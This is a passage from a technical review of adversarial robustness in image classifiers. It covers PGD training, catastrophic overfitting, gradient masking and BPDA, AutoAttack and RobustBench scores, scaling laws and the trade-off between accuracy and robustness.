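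It is unclear how much ties matter in practice. Cevher shows that different starting points lead PGD to clearly different perturbations with similar losses. Exact ties should be rare, but a near-tie can have the same effect on a weight update of ordinary size. Latorre and colleagues designed an update based on the correct reading of the theorem, and it improved robustness on CIFAR-10 faster early in training. However, PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation (a layer that rescales the signals inside the network), and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why.

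Theory also does not guarantee that alternating between attack and training will converge. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that it may fail to converge even for a linear classifier, although a robust equilibrium exists. In their game, each side responds optimally to the other's last move, whereas PGD training changes the weights only slightly between attacks. Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019), in *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning*, proved convergence for a method that updates the weights and the perturbations together. Their proof requires a loss that is convex in the weights and strictly concave in the perturbation, conditions they acknowledge deep networks do not meet. The evidence for PGD training is therefore mainly experimental. Mądry and colleagues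 found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily throughout training.

### Can PGD find the worst perturbation?

The loss has many local maxima inside the ball, so PGD could stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this on a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball until the loss stopped rising.

The runs ended at maxima about as far apart as random points in the ball would be, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other. Some pointed against the gradient at the original image, so a linear approximation would never have led to them. But the final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers, both for ordinary networks and for adversarially trained ones, whose losses were much lower. If nearly all the maxima have similar losses, it hardly matters which one PGD finds.

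Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't rule out a much higher maximum that is hard to reach. If 100,000 random starts all miss such a maximum, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 starts in 100,000 lead to it. In 3,072 dimensions, a region containing adversarial examples could be far harder to hit than that.

The perturbation with the highest loss may also fail to change the label, which is the attacker's aim. Suppose that one perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.2 and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes. The cross-entropy loss is 1.61, but the label is still correct because each wrong class has a probability of only about 0.09. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.45 and a single wrong class 0.55. The label is now wrong, although the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects the first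 perturbation and misses the error.

In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024) centred their criticism of the min-max formulation on this mismatch. Their attack maximises each wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, one class at a time, then keeps the perturbation with the largest gap. Training still adjusts the weights to minimise cross-entropy, so the attacker and defender no longer optimise the same quantity. In Cevher's account of the experiments, this removed robust overfitting, the gradual loss of robust accuracy on test images late in training.

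### The first-order adversary

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from the clustered losses that no first-order attacker will find significantly higher maxima than PGD does. A first-order attacker uses only the gradients of the loss with respect to the input. If the conjecture holds, a network trained to withstand PGD should withstand every first-order attack.

They compare this with cryptography. Someone with unlimited time can break most ciphers by trying every key, so cryptographers promise security only against attackers whose computing time grows at most polynomially with the key's length. Mądry and colleagues limit the attacker's information instead, on the grounds that nearly all of machine learning relies on first-order methods.

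The analogy with cryptography is useful, but it makes the first-order limit look stronger than it is. The cryptographic limit covers every algorithm that runs within the allowed time, including those that nobody has invented yet. The first-order limit covers only one family of methods, and an attacker can use others. The conjecture also covers only the perturbations that gradient methods can find, while robust risk accounts for every perturbation in the norm ball.

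An attacker without access to the network's gradients should do worse still. When Mądry and colleagues built PGD examples on an independently trained copy of their CIFAR-10 network, the original network classified 64.2% of them correctly. With direct access to the original network's gradients, the same attack reduced its accuracy to 50.0%.

### Larger networks and the main results

A straight line may be enough to separate a few data points of two classes, but separating the squares around those points can require a line with many bends, which a small network may not be able to represent.

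Madry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by starting with a network that had two filters in its first layer and repeatedly doubling its size. The smallest networks learned to classify digits under ordinary training, but under PGD training at a radius of 0.3 they became constant classifiers, giving every image the same label and getting only about one in ten right. Larger networks reached a lower loss on adversarial examples.

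On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times as wide raised the clean accuracy of PGD-trained networks from 79.4% to 87.3%, but raised robust accuracy only from 43.7% to 45.8%. Extra width therefore mostly recovered clean accuracy that the smaller network had lost. The table shows how the wide network performed after three kinds of training, with attacks at 8/255.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
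|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The MNIST results were much better. An ordinary network scored 99.2% on clean digits but 6.4% under FGSM at a radius of 0.3. The PGD-trained network scored 98.8% on clean digits and 95.6% under FGSM. Its accuracy fell to 93.2% under one PGD run of 40 steps and to 89.3% under the strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 random starts. The difference of almost four points comes only from the extra steps and starts, so a robust accuracy means little without a description of the attack.

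The MNIST network relied on thresholding its input pixels. Only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer did anything, and each of these had a single nonzero weight. Together with the ReLU, such a filter outputs zero for any pixel below a certain brightness. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, an attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.3 without affecting the next layer. This suits MNIST, where almost every pixel is black or white, and it may help to explain why the success did not carry over to colour photographs. Thresholding was not sufficient on its own. When Mądry and colleagues built such features into a network by hand and trained it without attacks, PGD fooled it on every test image. The adversarially trained network also had a limited range of protection, as its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack radius exceeded the training radius of 0.3.

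Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited others to attack the networks. Later tests of the same training method suggest that it gives real protection, but that testing with PGD overstates robustness by a few points. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) quotes results from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) for newly trained, smaller CIFAR-10 networks. At 8/255, these networks scored 48.4% under PGD with 10 steps, 46.3% with 50 steps, and 44.3% under AutoAttack, a stronger attack that is a standard ensemble of four.

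### Why one-step training can collapse

The FGSM-trained network in the table was more accurate on images attacked with FGSM than on clean ones, yet PGD fooled it every time. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label and produces only a narrow range of patterns. Mądry and colleagues concluded that the network had overfitted to these patterns, which earlier work had called label leaking.

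Training can lower a network's loss on FGSM examples either by making the network robust or by curving the loss surface so that the gradient at the image leads FGSM to a corner of the ball where the loss is low. The earlier example of a loss that peaks at 0.05 and has dropped again by 0.1 shows the second outcome, in which the training loss is low but robust risk remains high. Danskin's theorem relies on the gradient at the inner maximum, and FGSM no longer finds a point close to that maximum, so the weight updates stop reducing robust risk. PGD is harder to evade in this way because it recomputes the gradient at every step.

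The collapse, usually called catastrophic overfitting, tends to be abrupt. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), robust accuracy on test images falls to nearly zero after a certain epoch (one pass through the training data). In one experiment, Mehouachi and Jabari did three training runs with a one-step attack, changing only the random seed. Two runs finished normally, but in the third, accuracy under PGD fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37.

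One-step training remains attractive because it is fast. In the *FastAT Benchmark* results, PGD training took about 3.5 times as long as FGSM training. Mehouachi and Jabari compared several one-step methods on wide CIFAR-10 networks. The results shown here are averages of three runs.

| One-step method | AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 | Clean accuracy at 8/255 | AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 | AutoAttack accuracy at 12/255 |
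|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.6% | 84.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM from a random start | 54.9% | 80.1% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with stronger noise | 59.8% | 74.7% | 41.7% | 30.2% |
| $\ell_p$-FGSM (their method) | 62.1% | 79.8% | 42.4% | 32.1% |

At a radius of 4/255, plain FGSM training works almost as well as the best alternative. Mądry and colleagues had already noted that in small balls the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar examples. At 8/255, plain FGSM training gives the highest clean accuracy in the table but no robust accuracy, so someone who tested only on clean images would choose the worst defence. ImageNet networks also collapsed, with accuracy under PGD of 25.9% at 4/255 and 0.08% at 6/255.

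Mehouachi and Jabari attribute the collapse to gradients that concentrate in a few pixels. They measure concentration with a participation ratio, $(\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2)^2$, which estimates how many entries of the gradient $g$ really matter. For a gradient of $(1, 1)$ it is 2, and for $(0.9, 0.1)$ it is about 1.2. FGSM moves both inputs by the full $\epsilon$ in either case, even though in the second case one of them hardly affects the loss. Their method replaces the sign step with

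$$\delta_i=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

At $p=\infty$ this is FGSM. At $p=2$ the step is proportional to the gradient, so the second input in the example moves by only about $0.11\epsilon$. The method chooses $p$ for each image and lowers it when the gradient is concentrated.

The participation ratio dropped sharply when networks collapsed, and the new step prevented the collapse in most of the experiments, but this doesn't prove that concentration causes the collapse. A lower $p$ also shortens the perturbation. For a CIFAR-10 image and $p=16$, its Euclidean length is at most about 61% of FGSM's, so the new step may work partly because the attack is milder. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* proposes instead that the network forgets features that several classes share, but its evidence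 is also correlational.

The gain over FGSM with stronger noise is less than one point in robust accuracy for 8/255 and about five points in clean accuracy. The new method also collapsed late in training with one setting on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. A simple precaution is to test the network with PGD during training and keep the version that scored highest. In the *FastAT Benchmark*, FGSM training with this precaution reached 37.3% under AutoAttack, seven points below PGD training.

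### The TRADES loss

PGD training uses only the perturbed images, so the clean images influence the weights only indirectly. Zhang and colleagues, who split robust error into standard error and boundary error, gave each part its own term in a training loss called TRADES:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

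The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to penalise the largest change in the network's output within the ball. Like the prediction-change definition of robustness, this term compares the network's outputs with each other and needs no label. Shaham and colleagues describe an earlier method with a similar term. At $\beta=0$ the formula is ordinary training. Increasing the weight $\beta$ favours a network whose output changes less within the ball, even if it makes more errors on clean images.

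## How is robustness measured, and how robust are the best models?

Nobody can compute the robust accuracy of a large network exactly, so researchers work with bounds. An attack gives an upper bound. If it finds errors in the balls around 55% of the test images, robust accuracy is at most 45%, and a better attack may lower that figure. A proof gives a lower bound. If a computer proves that the label stays correct throughout the balls around 30% of the images, robust accuracy is at least 30%. Neither method settles whether the network is robust on the other 15% of the images.

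The proved lower bound on robust accuracy is sometimes close to the upper bound found by attacks. For one MNIST network trained to make such proofs possible, the proved bound is 93.32%, and the attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) left an accuracy of 93.96%. The gap is usually much wider. Proofs often badly underestimate robustness unless the network was trained for them, as *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out, so most published scores are upper bounds.

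A common method of proof, bound propagation, computes bounds on each unit's output that hold for the whole ball. Each pixel becomes an interval from $x-\epsilon$ to $x+\epsilon$. To find the lower bound for a linear unit, the method takes the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative one. A ReLU is applied to both ends of its interval. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, no perturbation in the ball can change the label. The bounds can be loose because the method treats the units as independent. Suppose two units both output the same pixel value, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the intervals allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. This slack builds up from layer to layer, so a proof can fail even when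 no perturbation in the ball changes the label. Verification software can also have bugs. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of evaluation methods, cites work by He and colleagues that found bugs in three established verifiers.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing any errors from the ball. For example, a defence can round every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never moves. The measured robust accuracy is then high, even though the ball may contain many errors.

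In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences' designers had claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues traced the masking to three causes and developed a way around each.

| Cause | Example | How the attacker gets a useful gradient |
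|---|---|---|
| A step with no usable derivative | Rounding the pixels | Run the step normally, but compute the gradient as if it were a similar smooth function |
| Randomness | Randomly resizing the image at test time | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| A very long computation | A loop that repeatedly cleans up the image | Search over a new variable that only produces images the loop leaves alone |

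The technique in the first row is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For the rounding defence, the attacker rounds the pixels when computing the loss but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps.

These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, at the radius used in each defence's own paper. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of them, to 5% and 9% for two, and to 55% for one, on MNIST. Some of these figures are for the defence without the adversarial training that its designers had combined with it. The two defences that did not mask gradients both trained on adversarial examples. Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 47% accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.031, and the other had 15% at 0.015.

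Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms that should make a tester suspicious:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- Random sampling finds errors in the ball that gradient attacks miss.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit.
- A much larger radius does not help the attacker.

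None of these should happen if the attack works properly. For example, an attacker with no limit on the perturbation could replace the image with one from another class. But masking can also occur without these symptoms, and designers can cause it by accident. According to Talluri, research from 2025 found masking in networks trained with some settings of TRADES, the loss that balances clean accuracy against stability in the ball. Masking also inflated the scores of defences that clean images with a diffusion model (a type of image generator).

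### What the four parts of AutoAttack add

Athalye and colleagues had to adapt their attacks to each defence by hand. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning, so they combined four attacks into AutoAttack.

**APGD with cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, which cross the ball quickly. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stopped rising. It then continues from the best point it has found, which helps it escape the cycles that PGD with a fixed step size gets stuck in.

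**APGD with the difference of logits ratio** replaces the loss, because cross-entropy can mask gradients through rounding error alone. If the correct class scores 200 more than any other, softmax gives the other classes probabilities of about $10^{-87}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero. A designer can cause this just by multiplying all the scores by a large constant, which changes no labels. The replacement is

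$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 3, the loss is −2/7. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it at −2/7. The loss is positive only when the label is wrong, so raising it leads towards an actual misclassification. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

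**FAB** searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of the highest loss within the ball. **Square Attack** makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot stop it.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The table shows the accuracy of five CIFAR-10 networks under each attack at a radius of about 8/255. The networks are named after the researchers who trained them: Mądry and colleagues, Atzmon and colleagues, Pang and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and Wang and Zhang.

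| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, logits ratio | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Atzmon | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Pang | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Xiao | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% | 66.9% |

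On Madry and colleagues' network, the three gradient-based attacks nearly agree. On each of the others, at least one attack fails badly, and which one fails varies by network. Atzmon and colleagues' network has the scaling problem, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD with cross-entropy much more effective.

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks with AutoAttack. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of them. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. For the one exception, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of that from a test that had used 180 restarts. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

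### How RobustBench uses it

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at a fixed radius. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier because a standard test cannot reliably measure their robustness: those whose gradients are mostly zero, those with random components, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each input. Athalye and colleagues found masked gradients under roughly these conditions. The restrictions make the scores more trustworthy, but even a good defence can't appear on the leaderboard if it is of an excluded kind.

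AutoAttack can itself fail, so the software flags results that look unreliable, and a separate column gives the lowest accuracy under any known attack.

That column affects the order at the top of the ranking. Amini and colleagues took the leading CIFAR-10 network and added MeanSparse, an operation that removes small variations in the network's internal signals. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%. But an attack that used BPDA cut the modified network's accuracy to 73.10%, and RobustBench now ranks it second, behind the original. On CIFAR-100, the score with MeanSparse similarly fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, slightly below the original network's 42.66%.

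### Accuracy at every radius

A leaderboard score is one point on the curve of robust accuracy against radius. To get the rest of the curve from AutoAttack, a tester has to rerun it at each radius. A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve at once, because it searches for the shortest perturbation that causes an error on each image. Suppose it finds errors at distances of 0, 2/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 12/255 from five images. Three of those distances exceed 4/255, so robust accuracy at that radius is 60%, and at 8/255 it is 40%. Every point is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack might find a shorter perturbation.

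In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built ensembles of such attacks by repeatedly giving more passes through the network to whichever attack improved the results most per pass. They chose the ensembles on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images per network. With 12,000 passes per image, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve on all 13 test networks in $\ell_1$, 12 in $\ell_2$ and 10 in $\ell_\infty$.

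This comparison somewhat favours the ensembles, because it measures attacks against the best result from the same pool the ensembles were drawn from. At the standard radius alone, the ensembles did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 networks in $\ell_2$ but on only five in $\ell_\infty$, where AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. The pool also contains only gradient-based attacks, so Scionis and colleagues warn that it cannot faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. AutoAttack therefore remains the safer choice for a standard $\ell_\infty$ score.

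The curves show how much a ranking depends on the radius. When Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten radii in $\ell_2$, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. In $\ell_\infty$, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two. Some of these moves may be between networks that are almost tied. In $\ell_\infty$, only one pair swapped places at a radius larger than the standard one.

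Changing the norm makes a bigger difference. One CIFAR-10 network trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness kept 66.5% accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 but 9.1% at an $\ell_1$ radius of 12. A network trained for $\ell_1$ robustness kept 35.5% in the first test and 52.0% in the second.

### Where the scores stand

The highest scores on CIFAR-10 in $\ell_\infty$ come from work published in 2024 and 2025. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the WideResNet that leads RobustBench. A WideResNet is an image network with unusually wide layers. Wu, Song and colleagues then reached a higher score in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. The table also includes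 Wang and colleagues' 2023 network, which leads on CIFAR-100.

| Setting | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| | The same with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28%, later cut to 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | WideResNet with MeanSparse | 95.51% | 87.28% |
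| | Wu and colleagues | 97.00% | 86.06% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| | Wang and colleagues | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | Transformer with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The ImageNet and $\ell_2$ scores for MeanSparse come from AutoAttack. They may also be too high, since a BPDA attack lowered both of MeanSparse's $\ell_\infty$ scores on the CIFAR datasets.

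Madry and colleagues' network scores 44.0% on the same CIFAR-10 test, so the best robust accuracy has risen by about 31 points since 2017. An attacker can still fool the best network on a quarter of the images in one of the field's easiest datasets.

### Would larger networks and more data solve it?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far the current method can go. They trained WideResNets with between 6 and 316 million weights on sets of 5 to 100 million images from image generators of varying quality. They then fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data. For perfectly realistic training images, one of them is

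$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and $L$ is the TRADES loss on attacked test images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but the 0.48 remains. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a straight line that converts loss to accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

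A loss of 0.48 gives an accuracy of about 90%, the predicted plateau. With the best generated images the researchers had, the constant is about 0.56 and the plateau drops to 84%.

Progress towards the plateau is slow because the exponents are small. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. The computation needed for training grows with the product of the two, so halving both terms takes more than 350 times as much. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. That is several hundred million times the computation used for their best network.

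The laws were useful at ordinary scales. They indicated that the previous leading network was too large for its training data. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59%, about one point more than the previous leader. A larger run planned the same way set the record of 73.71%.

The plateau is much less certain than these results, because it comes from extrapolating far beyond any existing network. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted another formula, with a constant of 0.52, which gives a plateau of about 87%. The laws also describe only one family of networks and one training method, so a better method could follow a different curve. Wu and colleagues' 74.97% is well below the predicted limit, but it shows that the choice of architecture still matters.

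### Do the attacked images still show the right object?

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether a perfect score is possible. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of their research group labelled the attacked versions of those images and then the originals, and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions.

On average, the three people gave the original label for about 64% of the attacked images they saw. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The claim that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label is based on this estimate.

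Bartoldson and colleagues also used a stricter test for invalid images, which gave a smaller count. They called an image valid if at least two of the four raters, or one with high confidence, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of those, most raters made the same mistake as the network. One example was an altered image of a horse that no longer looked like a horse. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

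The study provides something that the earlier experiments on changing labels lacked, examples at the customary CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. A few clear examples are enough to show that the label is not constant in every ball, and three raters can establish that. They cannot establish how often it happens, for several reasons:

- The raters belonged to the group that ran the study. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three people are few.
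- The raters also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of these images, so the attack explains only part of the 10%.
- More raters could only reduce the count of 727, because a single confident correct answer makes an image valid.
- The attack targeted the network. An attacker who targeted people could do more damage, so 90% is not a measure of human robust accuracy.

The corrected score of 79.49% may also overstate the network's robustness. AutoAttack stops at the first perturbation that fools the network. If that perturbation makes the object unrecognisable, the correction drops the image, even though the same ball may contain another perturbation that fools the network and leaves the object recognisable. A fair correction would need an attack that searches only among valid images, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for research on such attacks.

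So a model probably cannot gain some of the missing 26 points without giving answers that people consider wrong. The study doesn't establish how many, but even by its own figures they are less than half of the 26.

### How much clean accuracy does robustness cost?

Papers on defences usually report a network's clean and robust accuracy, but not the accuracy of an ordinary network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table shows the average difference in clean accuracy from an ordinary network of the same architecture. Bunzel used a similar architecture where no figure had been published for the same one, so the last column covers only the 90 exact matches.

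| Setting | Robust networks | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Gap in clean accuracy | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points | −8.5 points |

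These averages include many old networks. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust networks rose from 60% for those published in 2020 to 77% for those published in 2024. The gap is larger when robust networks are compared with the best ordinary network of any architecture. Even the ten most robust networks in each setting trail that network by an average of 6 points on CIFAR-10, 13 on ImageNet and 21 on CIFAR-100.

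Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published sources instead of training the networks under equal conditions. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks in $\ell_\infty$ used additional training data, which may have raised their clean accuracy. For those networks, the gap may understate how much robustness reduces clean accuracy.

### Is the cost inherent?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable, and they constructed a distribution in which it is. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ in 95% of cases and $-y$ in the rest. Each of $d$ weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

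With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature gives almost no information about the label, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of only 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker can move every feature by up to 0.06, subtracting $0.06y$ from each weak feature changes the mean of the average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

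No classifier can avoid the conflict. After the attack, a typical input has a strong feature that points to the right label and weak features that point to the wrong one. It looks exactly like a clean input of the opposite class whose strong feature happens to be wrong. To exceed 95% accuracy on clean data, a classifier has to rely on the weak features in at least some of those cases, and the attacker exploits this. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with a clean error of $\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$ in this setting, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

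The proof is sound, but it depends on a distribution whose classes overlap after the attacker perturbs the inputs. Yang and colleagues found that the classes in common image datasets are more than twice the usual radius apart, so a classifier can in principle be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on them. The dispute is therefore about whether photographs contain many weak but useful features that a network can't replace with stronger ones.

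Much of the clean accuracy lost in robust training seems to be recoverable with more data. Wu and colleagues trained the same vision transformer on different mixtures of real and generated CIFAR-10 images. With only real images, it had a clean accuracy of 77.2% and a robust accuracy of 56.9% under PGD. When 90% of the images were generated, these rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. A larger network and longer training also raised both. If accuracy and robustness were simply in conflict, changes like these should have raised one and lowered the other.

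The weight $\beta$ in the TRADES loss is supposed to control the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but it did so only over a narrow range. Raising $\beta$ from 2 to 3 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 94.4% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.1 percentage points. Raising it to 6 lowered both accuracies.

However, robust training may still lower clean accuracy even though both figures have risen, because more data and longer training might have helped an ordinary network as well. Wu and colleagues' best network has a clean accuracy of 95.8%, about the same as the 96.0% that Bunzel lists for a standard WideResNet, but the best ordinary networks reach 99.5%. To measure how much clean accuracy is still lost, researchers would have to train an ordinary and a robust network with the same architecture, images and amount of training. If the gap in clean accuracy kept shrinking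 as the data grew, that would support Yang and colleagues, while a gap that levelled off would suggest that photographs do contain the kind of weak features Tsipras and colleagues described.

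## Why should the variance of predictions under noise reflect adversarial vulnerability?

To a first approximation, the same gradient determines how much a network's output varies under random noise and how far an attacker can move it. The variance under noise should therefore reflect vulnerability to attacks. Szegedy and colleagues gave a reason for doubt, since their networks tolerated noise far larger than the perturbations that fooled them. If the variance does reflect vulnerability, measuring it would take much less computation than testing with AutoAttack, because adding noise requires neither the network's gradients nor a long search around every image.

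Let $g(x)$ be a number that the network computes from an image $x$, such as the margin, which for several classes is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The prediction variance under noise is

$$V_\sigma(x) = \mathrm{Var}_{\eta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,[\,g(x+\eta)\,]$$

where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise that changes each input independently, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. To estimate the variance, a tester adds fresh noise to each of 100 copies of one image, runs them through the network and computes the variance of the 100 outputs. The image and the weights stay fixed. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, also treat the network as a black box, but they estimate an upper limit on its mean squared error under noise.

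### Noise in the input and disagreement between networks

Running one unaltered image through several networks gives a different kind of variance. The networks can come from separate training runs, as in an ensemble, or be drawn from the posterior distribution over a Bayesian neural network's weights. The spread of their predictions reflects uncertainty about the weights, whereas $V_\sigma$ reflects sensitivity to the input.

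The variance between networks can be zero while the variance under noise is large. Suppose $t$ measures a pattern that no real image contains, so $t = 0$ on all the data, and two networks have the scores $1+10t$ and $1-10t$. Both scores are 1 on every real image, so the variance between the networks is zero. But if noise gives $t$ a standard deviation of 0.1, each score has a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker can make either score negative by moving $t$ by 0.2. The average of the two scores is always 1, so neither noise nor an attack affects it.

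Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, proved that gradients cancel in this way in an idealised Bayesian network. Their proof assumes infinitely wide layers, unlimited data, a perfect fit and data that lie in a flat subspace. The average gradient over the posterior is then zero even if every network drawn from it is vulnerable, so agreement between networks is not evidence that any one of them is robust.

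### One gradient behind both quantities

For small noise, a linear approximation gives

$$g(x+\eta) \approx g(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\eta_i$$

where $g_i$ is the $i$-th entry of the gradient $\nabla g(x)$. The noise terms are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, so their variances add up:

$$V_\sigma(x) \approx \sigma^2\sum_i g_i^2 = \sigma^2\,\|\nabla g(x)\|_2^2$$

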